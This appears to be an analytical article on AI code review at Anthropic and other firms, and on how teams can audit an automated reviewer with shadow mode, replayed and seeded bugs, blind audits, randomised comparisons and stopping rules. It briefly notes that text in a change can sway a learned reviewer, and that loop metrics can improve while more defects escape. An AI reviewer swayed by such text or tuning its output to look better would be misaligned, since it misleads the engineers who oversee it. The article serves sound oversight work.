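From June to September 2026, the number of changes merged into Claude Code more than doubled, while the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. Anthropic repeated these figures when it launched Claude Ship, and The Tech Portal notes that nobody has checked them independently.

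If merges grow by a factor *g* and the revert rate falls by a share *d*, the number of reverts is multiplied by g(1 − d). With exactly twice as many merges and a 40% fall in the revert rate, that is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, so reverts rise by a fifth. The number would fall only if the revert rate dropped by more than half, and a company would probably have reported a drop that large.

An increase in the number of reverts matters because Wang wants to reduce the total time people spend reviewing code and fixing what bad code breaks. The team uses revert and incident rates as its guardrail, but the time it spends undoing mistakes depends on how many there are. A 20% rise in reverts could increase that time even though the revert rate fell. The team may still be better off overall, since it also merged twice as many changes.

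The rate could also have fallen because the mix of changes shifted. In the invented example below, the team merges 1,000 more low-risk changes than before and the same number of other changes.

| | June | September |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk changes merged | 200 | 1,200 |
| Other changes merged | 800 | 800 |
| Low-risk changes reverted (0.5%) | 1 | 6 |
| Other changes reverted (3%) | 24 | 24 |
| Revert rate for all changes | 2.5% | 1.5% |

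If low-risk changes make up a larger share of merges, the overall revert rate can fall by 40% as merges double, even though neither low-risk nor high-risk changes have become safer. Coding agents make small fixes to wording and documentation easier, so some shift like this is likely. Revert rates for each risk tier would show how much of the fall it explains.

Feature flags can also lower the revert rate. When a new feature causes problems, the team can switch off its flag instead of reverting the code. If more changes had flags in September than in June, fewer defects would have ended in a revert.

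Real improvement is also plausible. Newer models may have written better code, and the team has worked on its reviewer. Engineers collect changes that caused incidents or reverts, confirm where each bug was, and test the reviewer on them every day. But the reported totals don't show whether the results reflect better code and better review or just a different mix of changes.

Customers who switch on Claude Approvals shouldn't expect the same result, because the figures come from a team that still requires human approval for ordinary product changes, tests new features on its own employees first and releases them gradually. Anthropic describes Claude's review there as "one layer of a broader process". The 40% fall and the 30,000 changes a day, paired in @IT's headline, come from different codebases. The fall is for Claude Code, which has its own repository, and the 30,000 a day, up from about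 2,500 in May, is for Anthropic's main shared repository.

### A change that went through more than 50 rounds

When one agent reviews a change and another repairs it, the cycle can repeat many times. One internal change to Claude Code's command-line program went through more than 50 rounds of review and repair in a single night. The team traced the code that the reviewer kept flagging and found that about 59% of it had been there at the first review, so the reviewer had been finding old bugs a few at a time.

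InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes the reviewer as spending most of its effort on "pre-existing code". In @IT's fuller account, this means code present at the first review, which could include code added by the change itself. The other 41% must have been added during the loop, presumably by the repairs. The agents were therefore missing old bugs and also adding new code that they then had to review.

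This casts doubt on how complete any single review is. A first review with five good findings looks thorough, but the author can't tell whether the change contains six bugs or thirty.

False or trivial findings prolong the review loop when the author is an agent. A person can ignore a minor comment, but an agent tends to act on every one, and each edit leads to another review. Anthropic's documentation from before Claude Ship gives an average price of $15 to $25 per review, so 50 full reviews would have cost a customer between $750 and $1,250.

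Repeating the review until it finds nothing can also let a defect through by chance. Suppose a repair fails to remove a serious defect, and each review has a 72% chance of catching it. The defect then has a 28% chance of passing the first review. If the agents repeat the review until one finds nothing, the chance that the defect passes rises to 63% within three reviews and 81% within five. These figures assume that the reviews are independent and that the agents don't keep earlier findings. Reviews by the same model probably resemble each other, which would make the effect smaller. Keeping each finding open until someone has confirmed the repair would prevent much of the effect.

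The team responded by changing its rules for repeated reviews. According to paddo, the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. The results for internal changes were:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Passed after one round of review and repair | 65% | 78% |
| Needed five or more rounds | 8.9% | 1.5% |
| Average number of reviews before passing | 2.08 | 1.32 |

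Shorter loops save time and money, but a reviewer can shorten them either by finding more in the first round or by raising less in later ones. Anthropic suggests in its documentation that customers tell Code Review to post only important findings after the first review. This would reduce the number of rounds even if the reviewer found no additional bugs. The team also tracks recall, and its written priorities rank catching bugs above reducing rounds. Without a measure of recall, the figures in the table could improve while more defects escaped.

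### When two reviewers miss the same defect

On the Claude Code team, Claude writes most of the code, reviews it and votes on the findings. It also explains the code to the team members, who don't keep a complete picture of it in their heads and don't think they need one. Paddo's main objection to this process is that if Claude misunderstands how part of the system works, the same mistake could turn up in the code, the review and the explanation.

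Voting doesn't solve this problem, because a bug that no agent raised never reaches a vote. Votes mainly remove false alarms, but they can also remove real findings. Suppose five agents each have a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a real bug, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the panel rejects the bug about 6% of the time. If they all make the same errors, it rejects the bug 20% of the time, the same as a single agent.

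The same reasoning applies to missed defects. Let *a* be the share of defects that one reviewer misses and *b* the share that another misses. If the misses are independent, the share that both miss is

a × b

Without that assumption, it is

a × (the share of the first reviewer's misses that the second also misses)

The public bugs in CRBugBench were chosen so that people had caught 50% of them before merging. Claude Opus 5 caught 71.9%. If their misses were independent, both would have missed the same 14% of bugs (0.5 × 0.281), and together they would have caught 86%. But Opus 5 missed 35.8% of the bugs that people had missed, so both missed the same 17.9% (0.5 × 0.358), and together they caught 82.1%.

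| | Caught by at least one | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 86.0% | 14.0% |
| Actual result | 82.1% | 17.9% |
| Complete overlap | 71.9% | 28.1% |

Because people and Opus 5 tend to miss the same bugs, about 27% more bugs get past both than if their misses were independent. That increase is moderate, and together they still caught far more bugs than either did alone. The estimate is rough because Yang and colleagues collected the two groups of bugs in different ways, and in some projects nobody may have looked closely at the changes whose bugs were found later.

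Two reviewers with nothing in common can still miss the same bugs, because some bugs are harder than others. Suppose half of all bugs are easy, with each reviewer catching 90% of them, and half are hard, with each catching 40%. Each reviewer catches 65% overall, so if their misses were independent across all bugs, the two together would catch 88%. But when one reviewer's success on a particular bug has no influence on the other's, together they catch 99% of the easy bugs and only 64% of the hard ones, or about 82% overall.

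Anthropic reports that several human and automated reviews, as well as unit tests, missed a bug in Claude Code. The bug kept discarding the model's record of its earlier reasoning, so Claude continued working while increasingly forgetting why it had chosen its actions. It arose from the way Claude Code's handling of context interacted with two other parts of the system, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. A reviewer from another company might well have missed it too, because the reviewers lacked information about how the parts would behave together.

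Two similar models probably overlap more in which bugs they catch than a person and a model do. Yang and colleagues found that upgrading to Opus 5 lost at most 1.2% of bugs. If that is a share of all the bugs, running the older Opus 4.8 as well would catch at most about one more bug in every hundred. If the two models missed bugs independently, it would catch about 16 more, since Opus 5 missed 28.1% and Opus 4.8 caught 58.3%. Part of the reason for the gap is that Opus 5 is the stronger reviewer, and a second model of equal strength might add more. Still, a team that multiplied the two miss rates would greatly overestimate the value of the second review.

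The problem may be greater when a model reviews code that it has already checked. Suppose Claude writes code with 100 defects and finds 72 of them before submitting the change. A second reviewer with the same 72% recall, whose misses were independent of Claude's, would find about 20 of the remaining 28 and miss about eight. But Claude has already missed those 28, so another Claude agent will probably find fewer. If it found 30% of them, it would miss about 20. The 30% is an assumption, and the true figure for the Claude Code team could be higher, since the second agent starts with a fresh conversation and different instructions.

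### Whether another company's model helps

As a remedy, paddo proposes adding a model from another company as a second reviewer. In paddo's own projects, Codex, Grok or Gemini reviews the code after Claude does, and Claude then checks what they found. Logs from 20 September to 27 October contain 51 such reviews of changes that Claude had already reviewed. In 45 of them, the second model found at least one bug that Claude accepted as real, and in 29 it found a serious one. One of these bugs, which Codex and Grok found separately, counted a refund twice after a payment service timed out.

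Several caveats make these results less impressive. The serious bugs came from about ten changes, and one large change accounted for 12 of the 29 reviews that found a serious bug. Authors had edited some of the code between the two reviews, so a few of the bugs were new. Claude worked at a medium effort setting. It also decided which findings were valid, and judged about one in four to be wrong.

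The logs also lack the most important comparison, a second review of the same changes by Claude. In Anthropic's 50-round case, Claude kept finding bugs that had been there from the start, so a second review by the same model can find bugs that the first missed. It might also have found some of the bugs that Codex and Grok found.

The same article has some better evidence that models have lasting blind spots. When paddo had models redo past changes from a real codebase, Opus failed the same two tests on one change in all four runs, while Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. GPT-6 Sol left out the same instruction to users at four different effort settings, while Sonnet never left it out in 80 runs. Running the same model again would not have helped in these cases. But they involve writing code, not reviewing it, and paddo picked them as examples. On another change, no model from any company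 passed, so switching models doesn't remove every blind spot.

An informal test suggests the question a reviewer starts with may matter as much as the model. In Vagabond Research's *The Bug That Shipped*, five models wrote code for ten common situations and then reviewed their own work, over 3,000 trials. In open-ended reviews, they caught about 13% of the serious faults that appear only in live use. When asked directly about the relevant risk, they explained the fault every time.

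In one task, the models wrote a program to run scheduled jobs, and some added a lock to stop two parts of it from interfering with each other. The lock doesn't work across two copies of the program, so if a company runs two, customers can get the same email twice or pay twice. Four of the five models never mentioned this problem in an open-ended review, and the fifth mentioned it 8% of the time. In another task, the code loaded an entire database table into memory, but the review praised it for reading the table one row at a time.

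This is weak evidence about how models review their own code. All 3,000 trials cover the same ten situations, so they mostly measure how consistently the models miss those faults. The study used situations with known faults, and its direct questions gave away much of the answer. The models also reviewed their code in the same session they wrote it in, and they had no deployed system to inspect. Most importantly, the main comparison was between two ways of asking, rather than between self-review and review by a different model. The low catch rate could come from the vague request, from self-review or from both.

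The gap between the two kinds of question still suggests that a team could improve the reviewer with little effort by adding specific questions to its instructions, such as what happens if two copies of a program run at once or a table has 500 million rows. Anthropic's Code Review reads a file of such instructions. Specific questions won't help with kinds of failure that nobody on the team has thought of, and a reviewer with different blind spots would be most useful for finding those.

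## How to audit an automated reviewer

A team considering whether to let a model approve changes can't rely on another company's results, because its code and reviewers are different and most published figures mix the effect of the reviewer with the effect of choosing safe changes. The eight steps below let a team collect its own evidence. The team can finish the first three before the model approves anything.

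### 1. Write down the claim and the harm

A testable claim about the safety of AI review specifies the changes it covers, the harm, a maximum rate and a period for counting. An example is "Of the changes our policy approves automatically, fewer than one in 1,000 has a defect that loses customer data or blocks a payment, counting everything found within 60 days of the merge." Nobody can test the claim "our AI review is safe", because no particular result would contradict it.

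Rarer harms need larger samples, so the choice of harm largely determines how much work the audit takes. Most teams will need at least two claims, one about ordinary defects, which are common enough to measure, and one about severe failures. It also helps to convert each rate to a daily count. A limit of one defect per 1,000 merges allows one a day at 1,000 merges a day and three at 3,000.

An audit should also make a separate claim about each outcome. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* describes the customer service software company's trial of AI review. The hypothesis was that it could match or outperform human review on the correctness of changes, problems in production and speed of approval. A reviewer could easily be faster than people but do worse on correctness, so a team should decide beforehand which result matters most.

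### 2. Run the system in shadow mode

In shadow mode, people keep reviewing as before while the team records what the system would have decided. PagerDuty, which makes software for handling outages, was still at this stage when it published *Before AI Ships Code, Show Me the Receipts* (2026). Help Net Security reports that the Claude Approvals agent becomes active once a connected repository has a policy file on its default branch, so a team adding the file should make sure the agent is in observe-only mode.

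Suppose a team compares 1,000 shadow decisions with what its reviewers did.

| | People approved without asking for changes | People asked for changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System would approve | 560 | 40 | 600 |
| System would send to a person | 240 | 160 | 400 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The system and the reviewers agree on 720 changes, or 72%. But a system that approved everything would agree with them on 800, so overall agreement is a poor measure. The team learns more by reading the 40 changes that the system would have approved but people sent back. If 30 of those were sent back over naming or style, the other ten contain faults that a person caught and the system would have let through, or 1.7% of its approvals. The 240 changes that people approved but the system would have sent back are worth sampling too, since some may contain bugs that the reviewers missed.

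The 560 joint approvals are weak evidence of safety, because a system that perfectly copied reviewers who approve changes with little scrutiny would also score well in shadow mode. PagerDuty tracks how often people approve an agent's changes without asking for revisions, and acknowledges that these changes may have been excellent or may have received little scrutiny. At the web hosting company Vercel, people had approved over half of the changes in one large repository without a comment, and 18% in under five minutes, according to *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026).

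Vercel's rollout is one of the best documented. For about three weeks, a model labelled each change as low or high risk. The team compared these labels with its own assessments and revised the prompt until the results met its accuracy targets. The labels then appeared in comments on each change, and low-risk changes started merging without human review only after that.

During the first phase, the label was already visible on GitHub as an informational check, so it could have influenced the reviewers. Anyone who wants an independent comparison should hide it. The team also spent those weeks revising the prompt. If it measured the final accuracy on the same code changes it had used for the revisions, the result would be too favourable, because the prompt had been adjusted to fit them. It is safer to freeze the prompt and then measure accuracy on a fresh batch of decisions.

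Dividing the results by kind of change makes them more relevant but less precise. PagerDuty sorts changes into 50 groups, by type of work and potential impact, so that a large number of documentation edits can't hide problems in a few database changes. But 3,000 shadow decisions split evenly among 50 groups leave only 60 per group, and 60 clean results are compatible with a defect rate of almost 5%. The company allows one rule to cover several groups, which solves the problem only if their changes are similar.

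Shadow mode also can't show how people will behave once the decisions count. Authors may write changes to fit the approval policy, and may test their work less, or more, when they know nobody else will read it.

### 3. Replay old bugs and plant new ones

Replaying means running the reviewer on changes from the team's own history known to have introduced bugs. The reviewer should run in its normal configuration. Yang and colleagues recommend that teams build their own benchmark this way, using the method behind CRBugBench.

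The method discards many candidates. The researchers linked 8,846 of 10,784 fixes for real bugs to a suspected cause, and only about three in five of the strongest links survived the later checks. At those rates, a team would need at least 210 well-described bug fixes to get 100 usable replays, and probably more, since it would have to use weaker links too. A small team may take years to accumulate that many, but an engineer can check each one, which should produce a cleaner set than automatic filtering.

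A team that cares mainly about outages can start with its past incidents. *AI Code Review at Scale* reports secondhand that the monitoring company Datadog reconstructed changes that had contributed to past incidents, ran OpenAI's Codex on them, and asked the people responsible for each incident whether the comments would have made a difference. Their local knowledge is valuable, but they already know what went wrong, so a vague comment about the right file may look more helpful to them than it would have at the time. Writing down the expected finding before running the reviewer would reduce this problem.

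The team should record whether the system approves or blocks each change, as well as what it finds. Suppose the reviewer finds the bug in 72 of 100 defective changes but rates 12 of those bugs as minor, and the policy blocks a change only for important findings. Its recall is 72%, but it would approve 40 of the 100 defective changes. The team should also replay a similar number of changes with no known bugs. Otherwise, a reviewer that objected to everything would get a perfect score.

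Even 100 bugs give only a rough estimate of recall. If the reviewer finds a share p of n bugs, a standard 95% range, known as the Wilson interval, is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

If a reviewer finds 72 of 100 known bugs, the 95% confidence interval for its recall is about 62% to 80%. With 400 bugs and the same share found, the interval narrows to between 67% and 76%. Recall for a particular kind of bug is much less certain. If the reviewer finds 14 of 20 configuration bugs, the interval is 48% to 85%. Checking each kind is still useful, because an average can hide a kind that the reviewer misses entirely. Pereira and colleagues divided the known bugs in CR-Bench by cause and found that none of the agents had caught any of the memory bugs.

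Replaying past bugs tests the reviewer only on defects that somebody eventually noticed. Engineers can also plant *seeded defects* to cover kinds of failure that the team fears but has never recorded. The technique comes from *mutation testing*, which *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) describes as making small, targeted edits to a program to check whether its tests detect them. Each edited version is called a mutant.

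Researchers have recently used mutation testing to evaluate AI judges as well as tests. *Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (2026) did this with language models that assess software design diagrams. The results matched human labels on which prompts and models were better, but some mutants were so easy to spot that a score dominated by them would overstate a judge's ability to find subtle defects.

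Planted bugs in code are often easy to find, too. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) gave students AI-written code with planted bugs, most of which were small, local edits. Agents do best on small changes and visible bugs, so a test set of one-line edits would overstate almost any reviewer's ability.

An auditor can make planted defects harder and more realistic in several ways. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) prompted language models to alter correct programs so that they still passed the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. The programs were short exercises, but the principle suits an audit because CI would stop a defect that fails the existing tests, whatever the reviewer did. *BuggyMLE* (2026) plants bugs in machine learning code and rates each for realism from 1 to 5. The lowest-rated bugs are changes that no honest engineer would make. Those in the middle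 are familiar operations used in the wrong place, such as rounding predictions when the score depends on their order. The highest-rated bugs could pass for ordinary mistakes, such as confusing the order of a sorted list with the rank of each item. A team could rate its own defects this way and give most weight to the results for those rated 4 or 5.

*Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) takes a more objective approach by measuring how many mutants couple with real bugs, meaning roughly that the same tests expose both. Some mutants are not defects, because the edited program behaves exactly like the original. A reviewer that rightly raises no objection to one of these is recorded as missing a defect. If ten of the 100 supposed defects in the example were such mutants and the reviewer flagged none of them, its recall would be 72 out of 90, or 80%.

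The team should keep the scores for replayed and seeded bugs separate. A reviewer that finds 45 of 50 seeded bugs and 27 of 50 replayed ones has an overall recall of 72%, but that number depends mostly on how many of each kind the team included. The 54% for replayed bugs is the better guide to how the reviewer will perform on real code, though with only 50 bugs the true figure could be between 40% and 67%.

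Text in a change can sway a learned reviewer, so each replay should keep the original description and comments.

### 4. Have people read approved changes without seeing the verdict

To measure directly how many defects are in the changes its system approves, a team can draw a random sample of those changes and have experienced engineers review them from scratch. Recall on known bugs isn't enough to work this out, because the number also depends on how many defective changes arrive. PagerDuty plans to sample changes this way once it allows automatic merging, because automatic approval removes the human decisions that were used to justify it.

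The auditors shouldn't see the system's verdict or comments. The team should mix in some changes the system held back and some with known bugs, so the auditors can't assume every change passed. Auditing 300 changes at 15 minutes each takes 75 hours.

If the auditors find no serious defects in n changes, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. This "rule of three" holds because, if a share d of changes is defective, the chance of drawing n sound ones in a row is (1 − d)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when d is about 3/n.

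| Changes sampled, with no serious defect found | Highest defect rate still plausible | Defects a day at 1,000 automatic merges | Same, if auditors catch half of defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 | 60 |
| 300 | 1% | 10 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 | 6 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 2 |

Therefore, even if the team finds no serious defects in 300 changes, there could still be as many as ten a day. To support the claim in step 1 that the rate is below one in 1,000, the team would need about 3,000 clean audits, or 750 hours of careful reading. It could spread this work over a year or make a weaker claim.

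The same arithmetic applies to reverts and incidents. Intercom reverted none of the AI-approved changes in its initial pilot of just over 100. Even if the true revert rate were 2%, the rate for human-written code in the company's frontend, a run of 100 changes without a revert would happen 13% of the time. In *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, Bates reports no production incidents after 500 AI-approved changes at Customer.io. If one change in 1,000 normally causes an incident, the chance of seeing none in 500 is 61%. If the new system doubled that rate, the chance would still be 37%.

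The last column of the table matters because auditors miss defects too. The known bugs mixed into the sample give a rough estimate of how many they miss. If the auditors find 15 out of 25, their recall is about 60%, and the limit from 300 clean audits rises from 1% to about 1.7%. This correction is too small if the known bugs are easier to find than unknown ones.

Another way to estimate missed defects is to have two people read the same changes independently and compare what they find. If the first finds 12 defects, the second finds 10 and 6 are on both lists, then the first found 6 of the second's 10, which suggests that the first reader finds about 60% of all defects. The total is then about 12 / 0.6 = 20. In general,

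N = n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers each person found and m is the number both found. Together, the two people found 16 different defects, so about four remain. Biologists estimate animal populations by the same method, called *capture-recapture*, and software teams have used it since the 1990s to decide whether to continue an inspection. The method depends on knowing which defects both readers found, so each auditor should keep a full list. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) shows how to manage with totals alone, but expects estimates that use the matches to be more precise.

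The formula assumes that all defects are equally easy to find. In the earlier example, where half the bugs were easy and half were hard, each reader would find 65 of 100, and about 48 or 49 of these would be the same bugs. The formula would then give a total of 87. The two readers would have found about 81 or 82 between them, so the team would believe that only about six remained, when the true number was about 18. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes versions of the method that allow bugs to differ in difficulty and testers in skill, and uses the method to predict how many bugs remain in software tested by crowds. These versions need more data. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) puts the minimum for a suitable estimate at four inspectors, which is more than most teams will want to assign. With two readers, a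 team should treat the estimate of missed defects as a minimum.

The estimate also fails when the two readers find no problems in common. *Context Engineering* (2026) applied it to a case in which ChatGPT, acting as auditor, found 12 problems and the other reviewer found none. The formula divides by zero when there is no overlap, so the paper used a corrected version, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, which gives 12. That would imply the auditor had found every problem, but the other reviewer's finding nothing is no evidence of that. A team would have the same problem if it used its automated reviewer as one of the two readers, since that reviewer has by definition found nothing important in the changes it approved.

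### 5. Send a random share of eligible changes to human review

An audit of approved changes counts their defects but doesn't show how many a normal human review would have prevented. To measure what it loses by removing that review, the team can randomly select some changes after the system approves them and send those to a person anyway. Random assignment avoids the kind of selection effect that makes Meta's comparison so hard to interpret. The team then counts reverts, repairs and incidents in both groups over the same period after each merge. It should count every change in its assigned group, even if an author asks for a review that wasn't assigned, because moving worrying changes into the reviewed group would bring the selection effect back.

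The number of changes needed in each group is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates to be told apart. The 7.85 comes from two common choices, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the test's *power*) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The last two columns of the table show how long it would take to fill both groups. The first uses 232 eligible changes a week, which is 58% of the 400 that Vercel's repository receives.

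| Difference to detect | Changes per group | Time at 232 eligible changes a week | Time at 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverts rise from 1% to 2% | 2,300 | 20 weeks | 5 days |
| Reverts rise from 1% to 1.5% | 7,700 | 15 months | 15 days |
| Incidents rise from 0.1% to 0.5% | 2,900 | 25 weeks | 6 days |
| Incidents rise from 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 | Nearly 4 years | 47 days |

At most companies, a randomised comparison can detect a large rise in reverts but not a doubling of incidents. A team with 232 eligible changes a week would replace the model several times before it had enough data to tell whether incidents had doubled.

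The groups don't have to be the same size. If the team sends only 10% of eligible changes to people, detecting a rise in reverts from 1% to 2% takes about 9,500 changes, roughly twice as many as with an even split. But people review only 950 of them, compared with 2,300 in an even split. The uneven split is therefore better for a busy repository with few reviewers.

In most published comparisons, people chose which changes were reviewed. At Vercel, 671 low-risk changes merged without review and none was reverted, while two of the 513 that people reviewed were. Phamous and colleagues call the 513 a control group and conclude that skipping review made no measurable difference. However, developers could ask for a review, and probably did so for changes that worried them. The reviewed group may therefore have been riskier to begin with, which would hide some of the harm from skipping review.

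Vercel's numbers are also small. If review had no effect, the two reverts among the 1,184 changes would both land in the reviewed group about 19% of the time. The company calculates an upper limit of 0.6% for the revert rate of unreviewed changes, using a slightly more cautious formula than the rule of three. The true rate for reviewed changes could be anywhere from 0.1% to 1.4%. The automated system could therefore be safer than human review, equally safe or several times worse, though a revert rate of several percent is very unlikely. Reviewers also left no comment on 70% of the voluntary reviews, so the comparison may have been between no review and a very light one.

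Intercom reports a revert rate of 0.53% for AI-written backend code and 5.39% for human-written code. The work wasn't randomly assigned, so engineers may have kept the difficult changes for themselves. PagerDuty suggests periodically returning a group of code changes to full human review to test whether the early results depended on enthusiastic volunteers. But other conditions may change between the two periods. For example, Stark reports that when the software company Ona introduced automatic approval, it also stopped assigning reviewers automatically and made authors choose their own. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of the two policies. Randomly selecting which code changes get full human review within the same week avoids this problem, because both groups are reviewed under the same conditions.

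A small study will usually find "no significant difference", so that result alone doesn't show that automatic approval is safe. To show that skipping review adds no more than half a percentage point to a 1% revert rate, the team needs about 6,200 changes per group. It should also decide in advance when to analyse the data. Checking after every tenth of the study and stopping at the first significant result raises the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 19%.

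Randomisation doesn't make reverts a better measure of escaped defects. Reviewers may also read less carefully if they know the system has already approved everything they receive, which would make human review look less useful than it was before. Hiding the system's verdict from them helps with this problem too.

### 6. Trace every escaped defect to the review that passed it

When someone finds a defect in released code, the team should identify the change that introduced it and retrieve the record of its review. To make this possible, the system must save a record at the time of each review, including the versions of the model, prompt and policy, the findings and their severity, the decision, and whether the review finished. Intercom labels every AI-approved change and logs it with its review comments, test results and merge. Ona keeps the agent's review comment in version control, with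 the time and the identity of the engineer who merged the change.

The record should classify each escaped defect by how the review failed, since different failures call for different remedies. If the reviewer never opened the relevant file, it may need better instructions or more context. If it read the file and missed the bug, the bug belongs in the replay set. If it found the bug but rated it as minor, the team should adjust the severity rules. If the review failed halfway and the change merged anyway, the policy has a gap.

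Tracing an incident to its source sometimes shows that a person approved the change that caused it. Vercel matched each rolled-back deployment to the change that triggered it and found that none of these changes had merged automatically. Only one had caused an incident, and it altered how the site redirects visitors. The classifier had marked it as high risk, and a person then reviewed and approved it. Without the trace, the team might have blamed the new system for an incident caused by a change it had correctly sent to a human.

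A team can combine the results into a single measure. Anthropic advises customers to compare the defects and vulnerabilities caught before merging with those that escape to production. If review catches 60 in a quarter and 20 escape, it caught 75% of the known defects. Some escaped defects take months to appear, so this share will look too high at first, and the team should keep updating each quarter's figure.

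Tracing misses defects that nobody has found or linked to a change. *RippleGUItester* (2026) examined records that connect changes to the bugs they introduced, and found that 11,910 changes, or 12.2%, had introduced at least one despite tests and code review. The paper calls this a conservative estimate, because some bugs go undetected and developers may find others without linking them to the change responsible. A team that links only half of its escaped defects will underestimate their number by half. If its engineers become too busy to trace defects, the count will fall and the team may mistake this for improvement.

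Judging whether a person would have caught a defect is harder than finding the change that caused it. Adams and colleagues had experts make this judgment for RADAR's incidents, but the experts already knew that the changes had caused incidents. A better method is to put the faulty change into the next blind sample and see whether the auditors catch the defect.

### 7. Repeat the tests after each change of model, prompt or codebase

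Audit results apply only to the configuration tested. A new model may miss some bugs that the old one caught, even if its average score is higher. At Ona, replacing the model counts as a material change to the review policy, and Stark writes that any edit to the criteria or the agent's prompt needs explicit approval from the head of product design and engineering. Requiring approval makes a named person accountable, but that person needs new test results to base the decision on.

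Some teams often change the reviewer's instructions without thinking of the result as a new configuration. Anthropic advises tech leads to rate findings once a month and limit the number of minor ones. It also advises teams to add a correction to the agent's instruction file whenever a review flags the same mistake a second time. Each of these edits could affect other findings. A practical compromise is to replay 20 or 30 important bugs after every edit, and the full set once a month and before changing models. At the $2.97 per review that Yang and colleagues measured for Claude Opus 5, replaying 100 bugs costs about $300.

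The team should test the old and new versions on the same bugs and count the bugs that only one version catches. In the earlier example, the upgrade gained 12 bugs and lost 9. A split at least that uneven would occur about two times in three even if the versions were equally good, so the net gain of three is weak evidence that the new version is better. Testing on the same bugs also reduces the number needed. Detecting a fall in recall from 72% to 62% takes about 340 bugs per version if the sets are different, but a shared set of about 155 is enough if the versions disagree on a fifth of it.

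The same agent can give different reviews of the same change, so each replay should run several times. An agent that catches a bug in three runs out of five can find it, but not reliably. Recording the share of runs in which it catches the bug also keeps the team from mistaking ordinary variation for a lost ability.

A replay set becomes less useful with age. At Vercel, engineers can click a link to report a wrong risk label, and the team adds confirmed mistakes to its tests. This keeps the set relevant, but if the team then adjusts the prompt until the system passes, the score no longer predicts how the system will do on new changes. The team should therefore keep some bugs hidden from whoever edits the prompt, and replace the oldest ones with defects that recently escaped review. Replacing them also helps when the codebase changes, because a reviewer tested on last year's modules may do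 badly on newer ones.

### 8. Decide in advance what suspends automatic approval

It is good practice to set numerical stopping conditions before a trial, because a team that already depends on automatic approval will be tempted to explain away bad results. Vercel wrote beforehand that it would end its experiment if the revert rate exceeded 5.1%, rollbacks exceeded 7.2 a week or team sentiment turned negative. The third condition has no number, so it would have been open to argument.

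The revert limit was also very loose for the changes that mattered. Vercel set it at three times the repository's overall rate of 1.7%, but only 0.2% of its low-risk changes were reverted. If the limit applied to the 671 unreviewed changes alone, exceeding it would have taken 35 reverts, when one or two would be expected at their usual rate. Phamous and colleagues also mention a safety threshold of 1%, which is much more useful. A stopping rule should be based on the usual revert rate for the changes it covers.

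Any such rule must balance missed problems against false alarms. Suppose a team automatically merges 1,000 changes a week and normally reverts 1% of them, or about ten.

| Suspend approval if reverts in a week reach | Chance of at least one false alarm in a year | Chance of stopping in the first week if the rate doubles to 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | About 50% | 70% |
| 20 | About 16% | 53% |

With the limit at 20, a doubled revert rate has a 78% chance of triggering a suspension within two weeks. That delay may be acceptable for ordinary defects but not for lost customer data. A single severe incident traced to an automatic approval should therefore suspend automatic approval for that kind of change until someone understands the cause, as Meta's controls for RADAR allow.

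Blind samples also need a limit on how many serious defects auditors can find before the team suspends automated approval. If one approved change in 1,000 has a serious defect and the team accepts that rate, a sample of 300 still has a 26% chance of containing at least one such change. Suspending approval after a single discovery would often stop an acceptable system. Waiting for two discoveries would stop that system only about 4% of the time, and would still have an 80% chance of stopping a system with a defect rate of 1%, if the auditors catch the defects.

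PagerDuty prefers to have engineering leaders decide when to withdraw autonomy, because the data can be ambiguous and the company's tolerance for risk may change. That is reasonable for lasting policy changes but slow when a problem appears suddenly. A team can let a rule suspend approval automatically and have a person decide when to restore it. The conditions for restoring it should be in writing, such as a confirmed cause, a new replay test and another period in shadow mode. Approval should also lapse if nobody has completed the scheduled audits, since missing results could otherwise be mistaken for good ones.

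People must also be able to take over when the team suspends automatic approval. At Vercel, the average reviewer's load fell from 13 changes a week to just over five. A suspension would immediately more than double that load, putting the team under strong pressure to restore automatic approval early or approve the backlog without reading it. Reserving some reviewing time, or agreeing beforehand which changes can wait, makes the team more likely to follow its own rule.

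## Which changes people should still approve

An audit can estimate how many defects an automated reviewer misses, but the team still has to decide which changes that risk is acceptable for. Some developers think coding agents have made human inspection unnecessary, some want a person to approve every change, and others want the amount of review to depend on how much harm a mistake could do.

### The case for ending human review

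In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that agents can now do everything review is for: find defects, enforce style, spread knowledge and keep a team aware of its code. He cites an estimate that developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review. He considers human review of agent-written code a dead end because the code looks right and passes its tests, so tired reviewers approve it without checking it carefully, and the review queue grows as fast as the agents write code.

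Despite his more absolute title, he would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable. Features, bug fixes, dependency updates and refactoring could merge once an independent agent had approved them. A person or a tool would still have to identify the high-risk changes.

The paper presents no new data. Much of its evidence comes from agents fixing reported problems in SWE-bench. But a reviewer has to find problems that nobody has reported, and the best agent in CRBugBench missed more than a third of the bugs that people had found only after merging. Monperrus's claim needs a randomised comparison showing that no more defects escape when people stop reviewing routine changes. No company covered so far has published one large enough to settle the question.

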